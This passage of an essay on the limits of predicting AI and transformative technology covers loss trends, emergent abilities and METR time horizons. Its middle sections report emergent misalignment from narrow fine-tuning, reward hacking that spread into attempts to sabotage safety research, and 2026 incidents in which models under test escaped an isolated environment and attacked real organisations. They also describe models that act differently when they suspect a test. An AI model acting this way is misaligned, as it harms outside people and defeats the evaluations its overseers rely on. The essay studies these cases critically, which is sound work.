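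Year-to-year changes in loss are harder to predict. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on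 the analysis, gives METR's range as four to ten.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break in the trend may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this possible but doubtful, and adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI was working through a backlog. The company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and one of its leaders described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Techkoll reports that the loss of models from Anthropic, a rival company, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This suggests that OpenAI's backlog may not fully explain the break, but the two companies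 measured loss on different texts, so nobody can compare the curves directly.

The break does not refute scaling laws. A scaling law predicts the loss for a given method and amount of computing power, whereas METR's lines show loss over time, which also depends on what companies spend and what their researchers discover. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effects of spending from those of discoveries. If gw is right, some people inside OpenAI could have foreseen the break, but almost no one outside could, because the company kept what it knew to itself.

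### Which abilities will appear

Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the model could do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero, or no better than guessing, as models got larger, and then rose sharply. This looked like von Neumann's threshold, and it worried people who thought a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

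Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with independent probability *p* has a *p*¹⁰ chance of answering correctly. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.98, the score rises from 11 percent to 35 to 82. Someone who gave credit for each correct token would see gradual improvement and could extrapolate from it. The paper found that many of the jumps disappeared with this kind of scoring.

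The reply explains the shape of many curves, but people often care about the kind of score that jumps. A computer program with one wrong token in ten is usually useless, and a bank wants to know when a model can complete a fraud, not how many of the steps it gets right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Forecasting the jump would require knowing that value beforehand.

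By 2026 this dispute had become part of a larger one, since much of the improvement no longer came from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do a great deal that the earlier one could not.

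The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky slightly overstated the case when he said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI's GPT-4 report also mentions a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nobody has a general method for predicting which tasks will follow the trend seen in smaller models.

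Averages over many tasks are steadier. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a person when a model can complete it half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about one of METR's updates, puts the doubling time for models of 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth in a year. The rate seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between two people's working speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

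The difficulty of a task for AI also does not rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Anyone who used the trend to predict what AI would do in a particular office would have been badly wrong, even if the trend itself held.

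The rate of progress also changes, and people disagree about why. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no change on the fourth. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique reached Anthropic later. That would make the second acceleration a repeat of the first, and more foreseeable than it seemed. According to Techkoll, OpenAI's break in loss in February 2026 did not show up in the broad indices of ability. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

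### Conduct that nobody trained

A model's abilities are what it can do if asked, while its conduct is what it actually does, including in situations its developers never considered. The experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) best shows how hard conduct is to predict. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. All the examples were about programming. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o never did.

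A second version of the experiment used the same flawed code, but the user said it was for a class on computer security. The model trained on this version answered the open questions normally, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the first version was deceiving someone, as if the training had strengthened a general tendency to do harm and not just a habit of writing bad code.

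The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, it gave other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. This was a case of unawareness, since the experiment was cheap and many groups could have run it a year earlier if they had thought of it.

Later work reproduced the effect and partly explained it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on sport. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), and rates reached 40 percent. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside the model that resembled a villainous character and predicted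 whether a model would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal conduct. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, the original team reported rates as high as 50 percent in a more capable model.

Those studies used deliberately bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes something closer to an ordinary accident. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage AI safety research 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating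 was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

A developer in 2026 therefore has grounds to expect that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area may make it misbehave elsewhere, and knows some ways to prevent this. Experiments gave developers this predictive rule, but only after the effect had appeared, and it covers only one cause of misconduct.

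### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers and testers reported unintended behaviour by AI models that affected people outside the laboratory. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records of security tests, in which models try to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed.

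Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. However, most runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so the rate among runs with an opportunity may have been far higher. The published total doesn't show whether the behaviour was rare or would have been common without a barrier.

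The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration. In a sense, they were following instructions. But in its fuller assessment in September, which also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models had found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it, and continued with the task. The company found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company's diagnosis of "a failure of operational security" along with two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

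The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had a case, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that in this case the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and found that agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 instances, by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

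AISI said it had not anticipated conduct this extensive and severe. It also acknowledged mistakes. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The testers also had not told the models not to deceive people, because they assumed that models with alignment training (training meant to instil acceptable conduct) would not need the instruction.

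In October AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. The same model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked about it separately. An examiner who relied on those answers would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

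### Unforeseeable, or badly tested?

Much of what went wrong in these tests was foreseeable. Engineers check network connections because misconfigurations are common, and setting a task with no solution is an ordinary mistake in writing exams. Researchers had also collected examples for years, mostly from games and simulated robots, of systems trained to achieve a goal looking for ways round the rules. AISI noticed its incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. An institute that gives a model internet access and a hacking task can reasonably be expected to consider that the model may attack the wrong target.

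The specific events were harder to foresee. No one could have predicted which run would go wrong or whom the agent would attack. More importantly, the testers assumed that alignment training would hold without explicit instructions, and they presumably had some evidence for this from earlier models. Better testing might have exposed the error sooner. These tests did expose it, but they were run where a failure could affect strangers.

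So the incidents mostly show poor testing. The first discovery that narrow fine-tuning could corrupt a model's conduct generally is a better candidate for something nobody could have foreseen with reasonable inquiry. Neither fits the "by design" thesis well. AI developers do welcome surprising abilities and have chosen a method that produces them, as Dupuy and Grinbaum expected of nanotechnologists, but the developers did not want the surprising conduct and have tried hard to prevent it. Still, the same method produces both, and a developer who knows this cannot call misconduct in general unforeseeable, even when its particular form is unexpected.

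More testing in conditions where a failure can hurt nobody is the obvious remedy, but it may reveal less about AI models than about most machines, which behave the same whether or not an inspector is present. In research METR published in November 2026, AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. The research found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their conduct may have improved, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Until testers can tell which, a good result is weaker evidence of how a model will act outside the laboratory, and more tests of the same kind will not make it much stronger.

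## Visions of transformative technology and the limits of prediction

In 2026, testers could not confidently predict how an AI model would behave outside the laboratory. Yet people who argue for building powerful technology often describe the society it will bring in ten, twenty or a hundred years. A vision, in this sense, is a public description of the future a technology will bring, offered as a reason to build it or to stop it.

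### The argument a vision makes

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge. It came from a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The participants listed twenty benefits that the combination could bring within ten to twenty years, including fast direct connections between brains and machines, and bodies that resist ageing and are easier to repair. The editors thought the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity, and evolution to a higher level of compassion". The German technology assessor Armin Grunwald writes in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* that the report quickly interested policy makers and research funders.

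In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Most cancer and mental illness would disappear, people would control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, and the human lifespan would double to about 150 years.

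Both visions suggest the same argument:

1. The technology is possible.
2. If people build it, it will bring a certain future.
3. That future is good.
4. Therefore people should build it.

"Possible" can mean that no law of nature rules a machine out, or that people are able to make it. The first is much easier to show, but the case for developing the machine depends on the second. That case also requires that there be no cheaper or safer way to reach the same future.

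Roco and Bainbridge came close to making this argument in full, since they recommended a national research effort. Amodei did not. His essay describes what might happen "if everything goes right", to give people something to hope for. He thinks market forces make the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. If AI is going to be built anyway, there is little point in asking whether to build it. But calling AI inevitable is itself a prediction about what governments, investors and voters will do, and Amodei, who heads an AI company, has an interest in people believing it.

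Amodei has since written more about the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as warning of a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Amodei's forecast for powerful AI has also moved a little. In his 2024 essay he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in the January essay he put it as little as one to two years away. He allowed in both that it could take much longer, and without a latest date the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

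### Popper and MacIntyre on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody could have good grounds for predicting the future of a whole society. The book criticized Marxists and others who believed they had found the laws of history.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
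3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny premise 1. Popper supported premise 2 with the logical point that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a chemist predicts next year's great discovery in full, including the reasons for believing it. The chemist has then already made the discovery this year. If the chemist leaves out the content or the reasons, we cannot learn from the prediction what people will know. Popper held that no scientist or calculating machine, or group of them, can work out its own future results before reaching them.

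Alasdair MacIntyre used a story in *After Virtue* (1981) to illustrate why radically new inventions cannot be predicted. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and for a radically new idea, that amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre thought that social life is partly predictable. People keep to timetables, for instance, and statisticians can estimate the number of colds next winter. He saw new ideas as one of several sources of unpredictability.

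### What remains predictable

Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can predict in detail a discovery that depends on a new idea. Popper's conclusion about history as a whole needs further support, because many predictions are not about the content of a discovery. He accepted that his argument does not rule out some conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats.

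Trends are one exception, because people can expect engineers to improve computer chips without knowing how, if they have done so every year for decades. Amodei predicts progress in biology in the same way. He estimates that major discoveries, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill is scarce. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold, but he doubts they could raise it a hundredfold, since cells take time to grow and some experiments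 depend on the results of others.

This is a prediction about how many discoveries there will be, so Popper's argument does not apply to it. Its weakness is that it relies on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and hardly any led to a tool like CRISPR. A cleverer biologist might have spotted the useful one sooner, or might have spent years on the others. The benefit of greater intelligence would have depended on how easy the useful fact was to recognise at the time, and the successful cases cannot show how easy that was.

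Physical limits also allow predictions. If current physics is right, nobody will ever send a message faster than light or build a computer that erases information without using energy. Such limits rule out some visions but leave an enormous range of futures open.

A third exception is a goal that people can already specify. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did so in 1969. People already had the idea of a moon landing and had long known the physics. Much of Amodei's list consists of such goals. Doctors can describe what a cure for Alzheimer's disease would do without knowing how it would work, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

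A prediction that someone will reach a goal does not specify the method, and side effects depend largely on the method. In 1925 a refrigeration engineer could reasonably have predicted that chemists would soon find a safe coolant, but not that the compounds they found would damage the ozone layer. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict a cure for Alzheimer's disease without knowing what else the cure will do. So even if Amodei is right about the goals, premise 2 of the argument needs a further reason to think that side effects will not spoil the result.

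### The record of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, which Albright attributed to long, steady trends in the price and power of electronics. This fits the idea that technology is easier to predict when it follows a steady trend. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident wherever they had no such trend to rely on.

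Most other long-range forecasts are hard to score. In a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found few forecasts of ten years or more that were precise enough to check and came with a probability. Reviewers can therefore disagree about similar records. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and thought their record was fine on the whole. The software engineer Dan Luu examined a different set of futurists and thought most of them had done very badly.

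Extrapolating a trend is also unreliable when there is little data behind it. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Two data points are too few to show what curve the progress followed, and the 2020 date fits neither linear nor exponential growth. If the speed grew by the same amount each year, it would reach only about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or four short words. If it multiplied by the same factor each year, it would pass natural speech, at roughly 6,000 bits a minute, by about 2013.

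The twenty years that the American workshop had allowed ended in 2022. By then some dozens of people, most of them paralysed volunteers, had tried implants for controlling a computer, and nobody was using one to work in a factory. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly communicate at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The workshop was too optimistic about the date, but Nordmann was probably too pessimistic in denying that any existing trend led towards speech. He was right, however, to warn against confusing such devices with machines that read thoughts, because the Stanford implant picks up the brain's attempts to move the muscles of speech.

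Forecasters have done much better over short periods. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas they had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

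That is strong evidence about questions written in advance and settled within months. A vision concerns outcomes decades away, including some that nobody has thought to ask about. Two sides that tie on short-term questions could both be excellent at long-term ones, or both hopeless. Checking a twenty-year forecast normally takes twenty years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mention a possible shortcut. Developers could train an AI on data in chronological order, having it predict each year before it sees that year's data. The same method could in principle test longer forecasts, for instance by asking about 1950 using a model that had read nothing written after 1930. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the method might be difficult and ineffective.

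### Deeper change, weaker evidence

Evidence about the future comes from the past and the present, so it is useful to the extent that the future resembles them. Transformative technology is supposed to make the future different, so the more change a vision involves, the weaker the present evidence about its consequences.

Amodei's predictions about medicine show this happening gradually. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and concludes that medicine was on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. If that rate held, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent cut, which he thinks possible, would take nearly 150 years. The trend therefore supports much of his prediction about cancer, but the 95 percent cut depends on treatments improving faster than the trend.

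The evidence for doubling the lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". He accepts that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing premature deaths, often in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing itself. The past trend therefore gives little support for another doubling, because its cause has run out. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum life of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples make a longer human life more plausible, but they do not show that anyone can achieve it.

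Amodei expects that if people lived to 150, pensions and health care for the old would become much easier to pay for, because there would be more people of working age for each retired person. That is true if people keep working past 100, but nobody knows whether they would choose to. Nobody knows either whether judges and company owners would keep their positions for eighty years, or how that would affect everyone born after them. Actuaries have excellent tables for lives of ordinary length, but they cannot use them to answer these questions.

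Some parts of a deep change are easier to judge because we have already seen something like them. Infectious disease kills few people in rich countries, so we have good evidence that life without most of it is clearly better. A supporter of Amodei's vision could say that it consists largely of such parts, each a modest step beyond something familiar. That argument holds for vaccines but is weaker for the vision as a whole, because the parts would arrive together and affect one another. Society had decades to adjust to falling child mortality, new drugs and automation, and nobody has experience of adjusting to all of them within ten years.

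The evidence for a promised technology is weak when the promise is large enough to transform human life. A company can have good evidence for a modest promise, such as a slightly better refrigerator. Supporters of a transformative technology may answer that a very large benefit is worth pursuing even at low odds, or that past technologies have turned out well on the whole. By giving either answer, they concede that their vision alone is not a reason to expect the future it describes.

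### Technology that changes the standard of judgement

Even someone who could foresee all the facts might not be able to tell whether the future is good, because technology can change people's values. For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon died. By the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep blood and oxygen moving through patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to ask whether these patients were alive. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death, and most countries later adopted some version of this. Anyone assessing the ventilator in 1940 would have used an idea of death that the ventilator would soon make doctors question. The contraceptive pill likewise helped change the views about sex, marriage and women's careers that people would use to judge its effects.

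Amodei's vision goes further, since some of its technologies would act directly on the mind. He hopes that drugs and other treatments will give people more moments of compassion, creative inspiration and meditative peace. If these treatments work, people will probably be glad of them. But their approval would be weak evidence that the treatments had improved their lives in other ways, because people would approve of a treatment that made them content even if it did nothing else for them.

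Nordmann considers which values someone could use to judge a transformed future, and rejects each option. Human nature can't serve as a fixed standard, because people have changed throughout history. Present values can't either, because the question assumes that the present no longer applies. Telling the people of the future what is good for them would be paternalistic, and accepting whatever they choose would mean giving up on judging. Nordmann therefore proposes replacing the question "What will the future bring?" with "Why should we accept this promise now?" People can answer the second question with the values they actually have, because it concerns a present decision.

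This is sensible advice about who has to decide, and when, but the difficulty remains, because anyone asking why we should accept a promise will want to know whether the promised future would be good. The difficulty is sometimes small. Hardly anyone in 1800 or today would prefer more children to die of smallpox, and it is hard to imagine a later society that would. Where old and likely new values agree, a change of values does not weaken the case. Redesigned bodies and moods are different, because agreement about them is least likely.

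### Turning an "if" into a "then"

Nordmann's best-known criticism is that speculative ethics often treats a remote possibility as a fact. The argument begins with "if" and the possibility, and continues with "then" and a duty that applies today. His clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That conditional is sound, but on the foreshortened version, anyone who now doubts the research is complicit in murder. Nobody has supplied the further premise this requires, that the research is likely to succeed within a relevant time.

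He adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that attention given to immortality is taken away from matters such as the electrodes that already change the moods of patients with severe depression. He contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first measured present conditions to find out whether the warming was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. They then looked for ways to slow it, and he observes that nobody calls for an ethics of life in a world under water.

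The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists considered only what already exists or is very likely, scientists would have no guidance while they could still change direction, and some of the most important ethical questions would go unasked. She thinks people should concentrate on what matters most, which can include unlikely events. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, and preventing it would take resources worth 50 of the same units. If the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the expected harm is 100 units, so the preparation is worthwhile.

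Roache is right that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention. But if the chance in the example were one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.01 units and the same preparation would be a waste. Visions seldom come with evidence that could show which case applies, so her rule is hardest to apply where Nordmann's complaint is strongest. The two positions are also less opposed than they look, because Nordmann objects to dropping the "if", and an expected-value calculation keeps it as a probability.

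The evidence needed to act on a prediction depends on how drastic the action is. Thin evidence may justify paying a few people to study a possibility for a year, but a national research programme, a ban or a charge of murder requires much more.

One of Nordmann's own examples shows the risk of setting the bar for credibility too high. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was a big assumption that there would be no human-level AI by 2050, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as a slide from "not certainly impossible" to "worth taking seriously", when the possibility "remains incredible". About twenty years later, Amodei reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models wrote most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. Bostrom's modest claim has held up well. The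 molecular factories that other writers were discussing at the time have not appeared, and neither has immortality. A thoughtful observer's sense of what was credible in 2007 was thus a poor guide to which of these possibilities would soon need attention.

### Reading a vision as evidence about the present

Grunwald agrees that we can learn little about the future from many visions, but thinks it would be a mistake to ignore them. Augustine argued around the year 400 that past and future exist for us only in the present, as memory and expectation. Grunwald argues that, in the same way, people make visions of technology from present materials and for present purposes, and that these visions affect the present whether or not they come true.

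Grunwald's main example is Drexler's imagined assembler, which nobody has built. He considers it refuted by the chemist Richard Smalley's objections, though Drexler disputed them. The idea still helped to create nanotechnology as a field, set off public fears and influenced the large American programme to fund the field. Another example is Germany's fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, inspired by the vision of a nearly endless supply of nuclear energy. Builders finished the reactor at a cost of about seven billion marks, but public support had collapsed, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster, and it never produced electricity.

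Grunwald suggests breaking a vision into its components. In Amodei's essay, the fall in cancer deaths is established knowledge, while the tenfold increase in discoveries is an estimate that present knowledge partly supports. Amodei openly assumes, for the sake of the essay, that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon. The hope that everyone should be free to choose what they want to become is a value, which other cultures might rank below family or duty. Separating these components makes the essay easier to argue with, because a reader can judge the cancer figures and the ideal of freedom independently.

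But we would lose something if reading visions in this way replaced asking whether they are true. Studying what the promise of a cure for Alzheimer's disease reveals about the fears of wealthy societies doesn't tell a patient whether the cure is coming. A government deciding whether to pay for a reactor also has to estimate whether it will work. Grunwald proposes his method as an addition to the study of consequences, for cases where there is almost no reliable knowledge about them.

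Another objection comes from within technology assessment. *On "not having a future"* argues that assessors have given much attention to the visions of a small elite, most clearly in nanotechnology, and have helped make those visions the background for public policy. Many people's hopes for the future never enter the debate. The criticism applies to any discussion that starts from a government workshop or a chief executive's essay. The remedy is to ask other people what they want as well, because ignoring the influential visions would not reduce their influence.

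Nordmann later went further, arguing that governing technology responsibly does not require looking ahead. He thought that looking ahead can blind people to the present and give them an illusion of control. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, answers that this argument takes anticipation narrowly, to mean preparing for what one knows will come. People also look ahead to plan a strategy, to explore several possible futures, or to examine critically the futures others promise. Urueña mainly defends this last use, and thinks Nordmann's warnings make it more necessary. This seems right, as long as those who explore a scenario do not later treat it as a forecast.

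### Predictions of disaster

Predictions of disaster ought to face the same tests as hopeful visions because they have the same structure. People who predict disaster argue that a technology is possible, that it will bring a certain future, and that this future is terrible, so work on the technology should stop.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply some of them in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently removes people's control over their future. In September 2024 they searched two large databases and found 233 entries, which they cut to 81 peer-reviewed papers by removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. They cite Nordmann's charge about the vanishing "if" and find that it applies to much of this writing. Many of the papers calculate probabilities or dates. One argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 at the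 latest, and another puts a 5 percent chance on human-level AI within a few years. Some simply assume that machines will become conscious. Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

The reviewers worry that exact numbers make guesses look like science. The complaint is fair when a number has no stated method or range, but a writer who calls disaster "a serious possibility" is also guessing, and gives readers less to disagree with. The lack of discussion of chips and politics is a more serious flaw, because it weakens the argument that what is possible will happen. The 2002 American report and much other hopeful writing have the same weakness.

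Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. That goes beyond their evidence, because finding bad arguments for a conclusion does not show that it is false or even unlikely. They acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view in the field and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search also ended well before the incidents of 2026, when AI agents under test attacked real organisations though nobody had asked them to. None of those incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they supply some of the evidence from present conditions that Nordmann asked for, and they make it harder to treat loss of control as purely imaginary.

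Predictions of disaster are also easier to judge as good or bad than hopeful visions are. People disagree about whether living 150 years in a redesigned body would be good, and their descendants may see it differently, but almost nobody, now or in the future, would approve of human extinction. It is therefore much safer to conclude that extinction would be bad than that a supposed utopia would be good. Predicting that a disaster will actually happen still requires just as much evidence.

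### Preparing for what nobody has imagined

MacAskill and Moorhouse make both kinds of prediction and, unlike most writers on the subject, also discuss what their list leaves out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They base this on trends, estimating that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people, so the combined total will rise sharply once the two are similar in size. The argument is about speed, so Popper's logic does not rule it out. A critic can still say that the need for experiments, factories and chips would slow progress. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the 81 papers, makes that objection to predictions of runaway growth in AI's own abilities.

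MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. People still think at normal speed, so leaders have a tenth of the time to make the same decisions.

They then list the challenges they expect, including new weapons, seizures of power and the moral status of digital minds, and admit that the list is incomplete. Technologies that nobody has imagined "might be most of them", and new ideas are even harder to predict. In their thought experiment, many of the main challenges were "not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for somebody trying hard. This is a case of unawareness, and they do not assign a probability to what they cannot foresee. They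 recommend improving decisions in general, because better decisions would help even with unforeseen problems. Their examples include building AI tools that check arguments and letting civil servants use advanced models.

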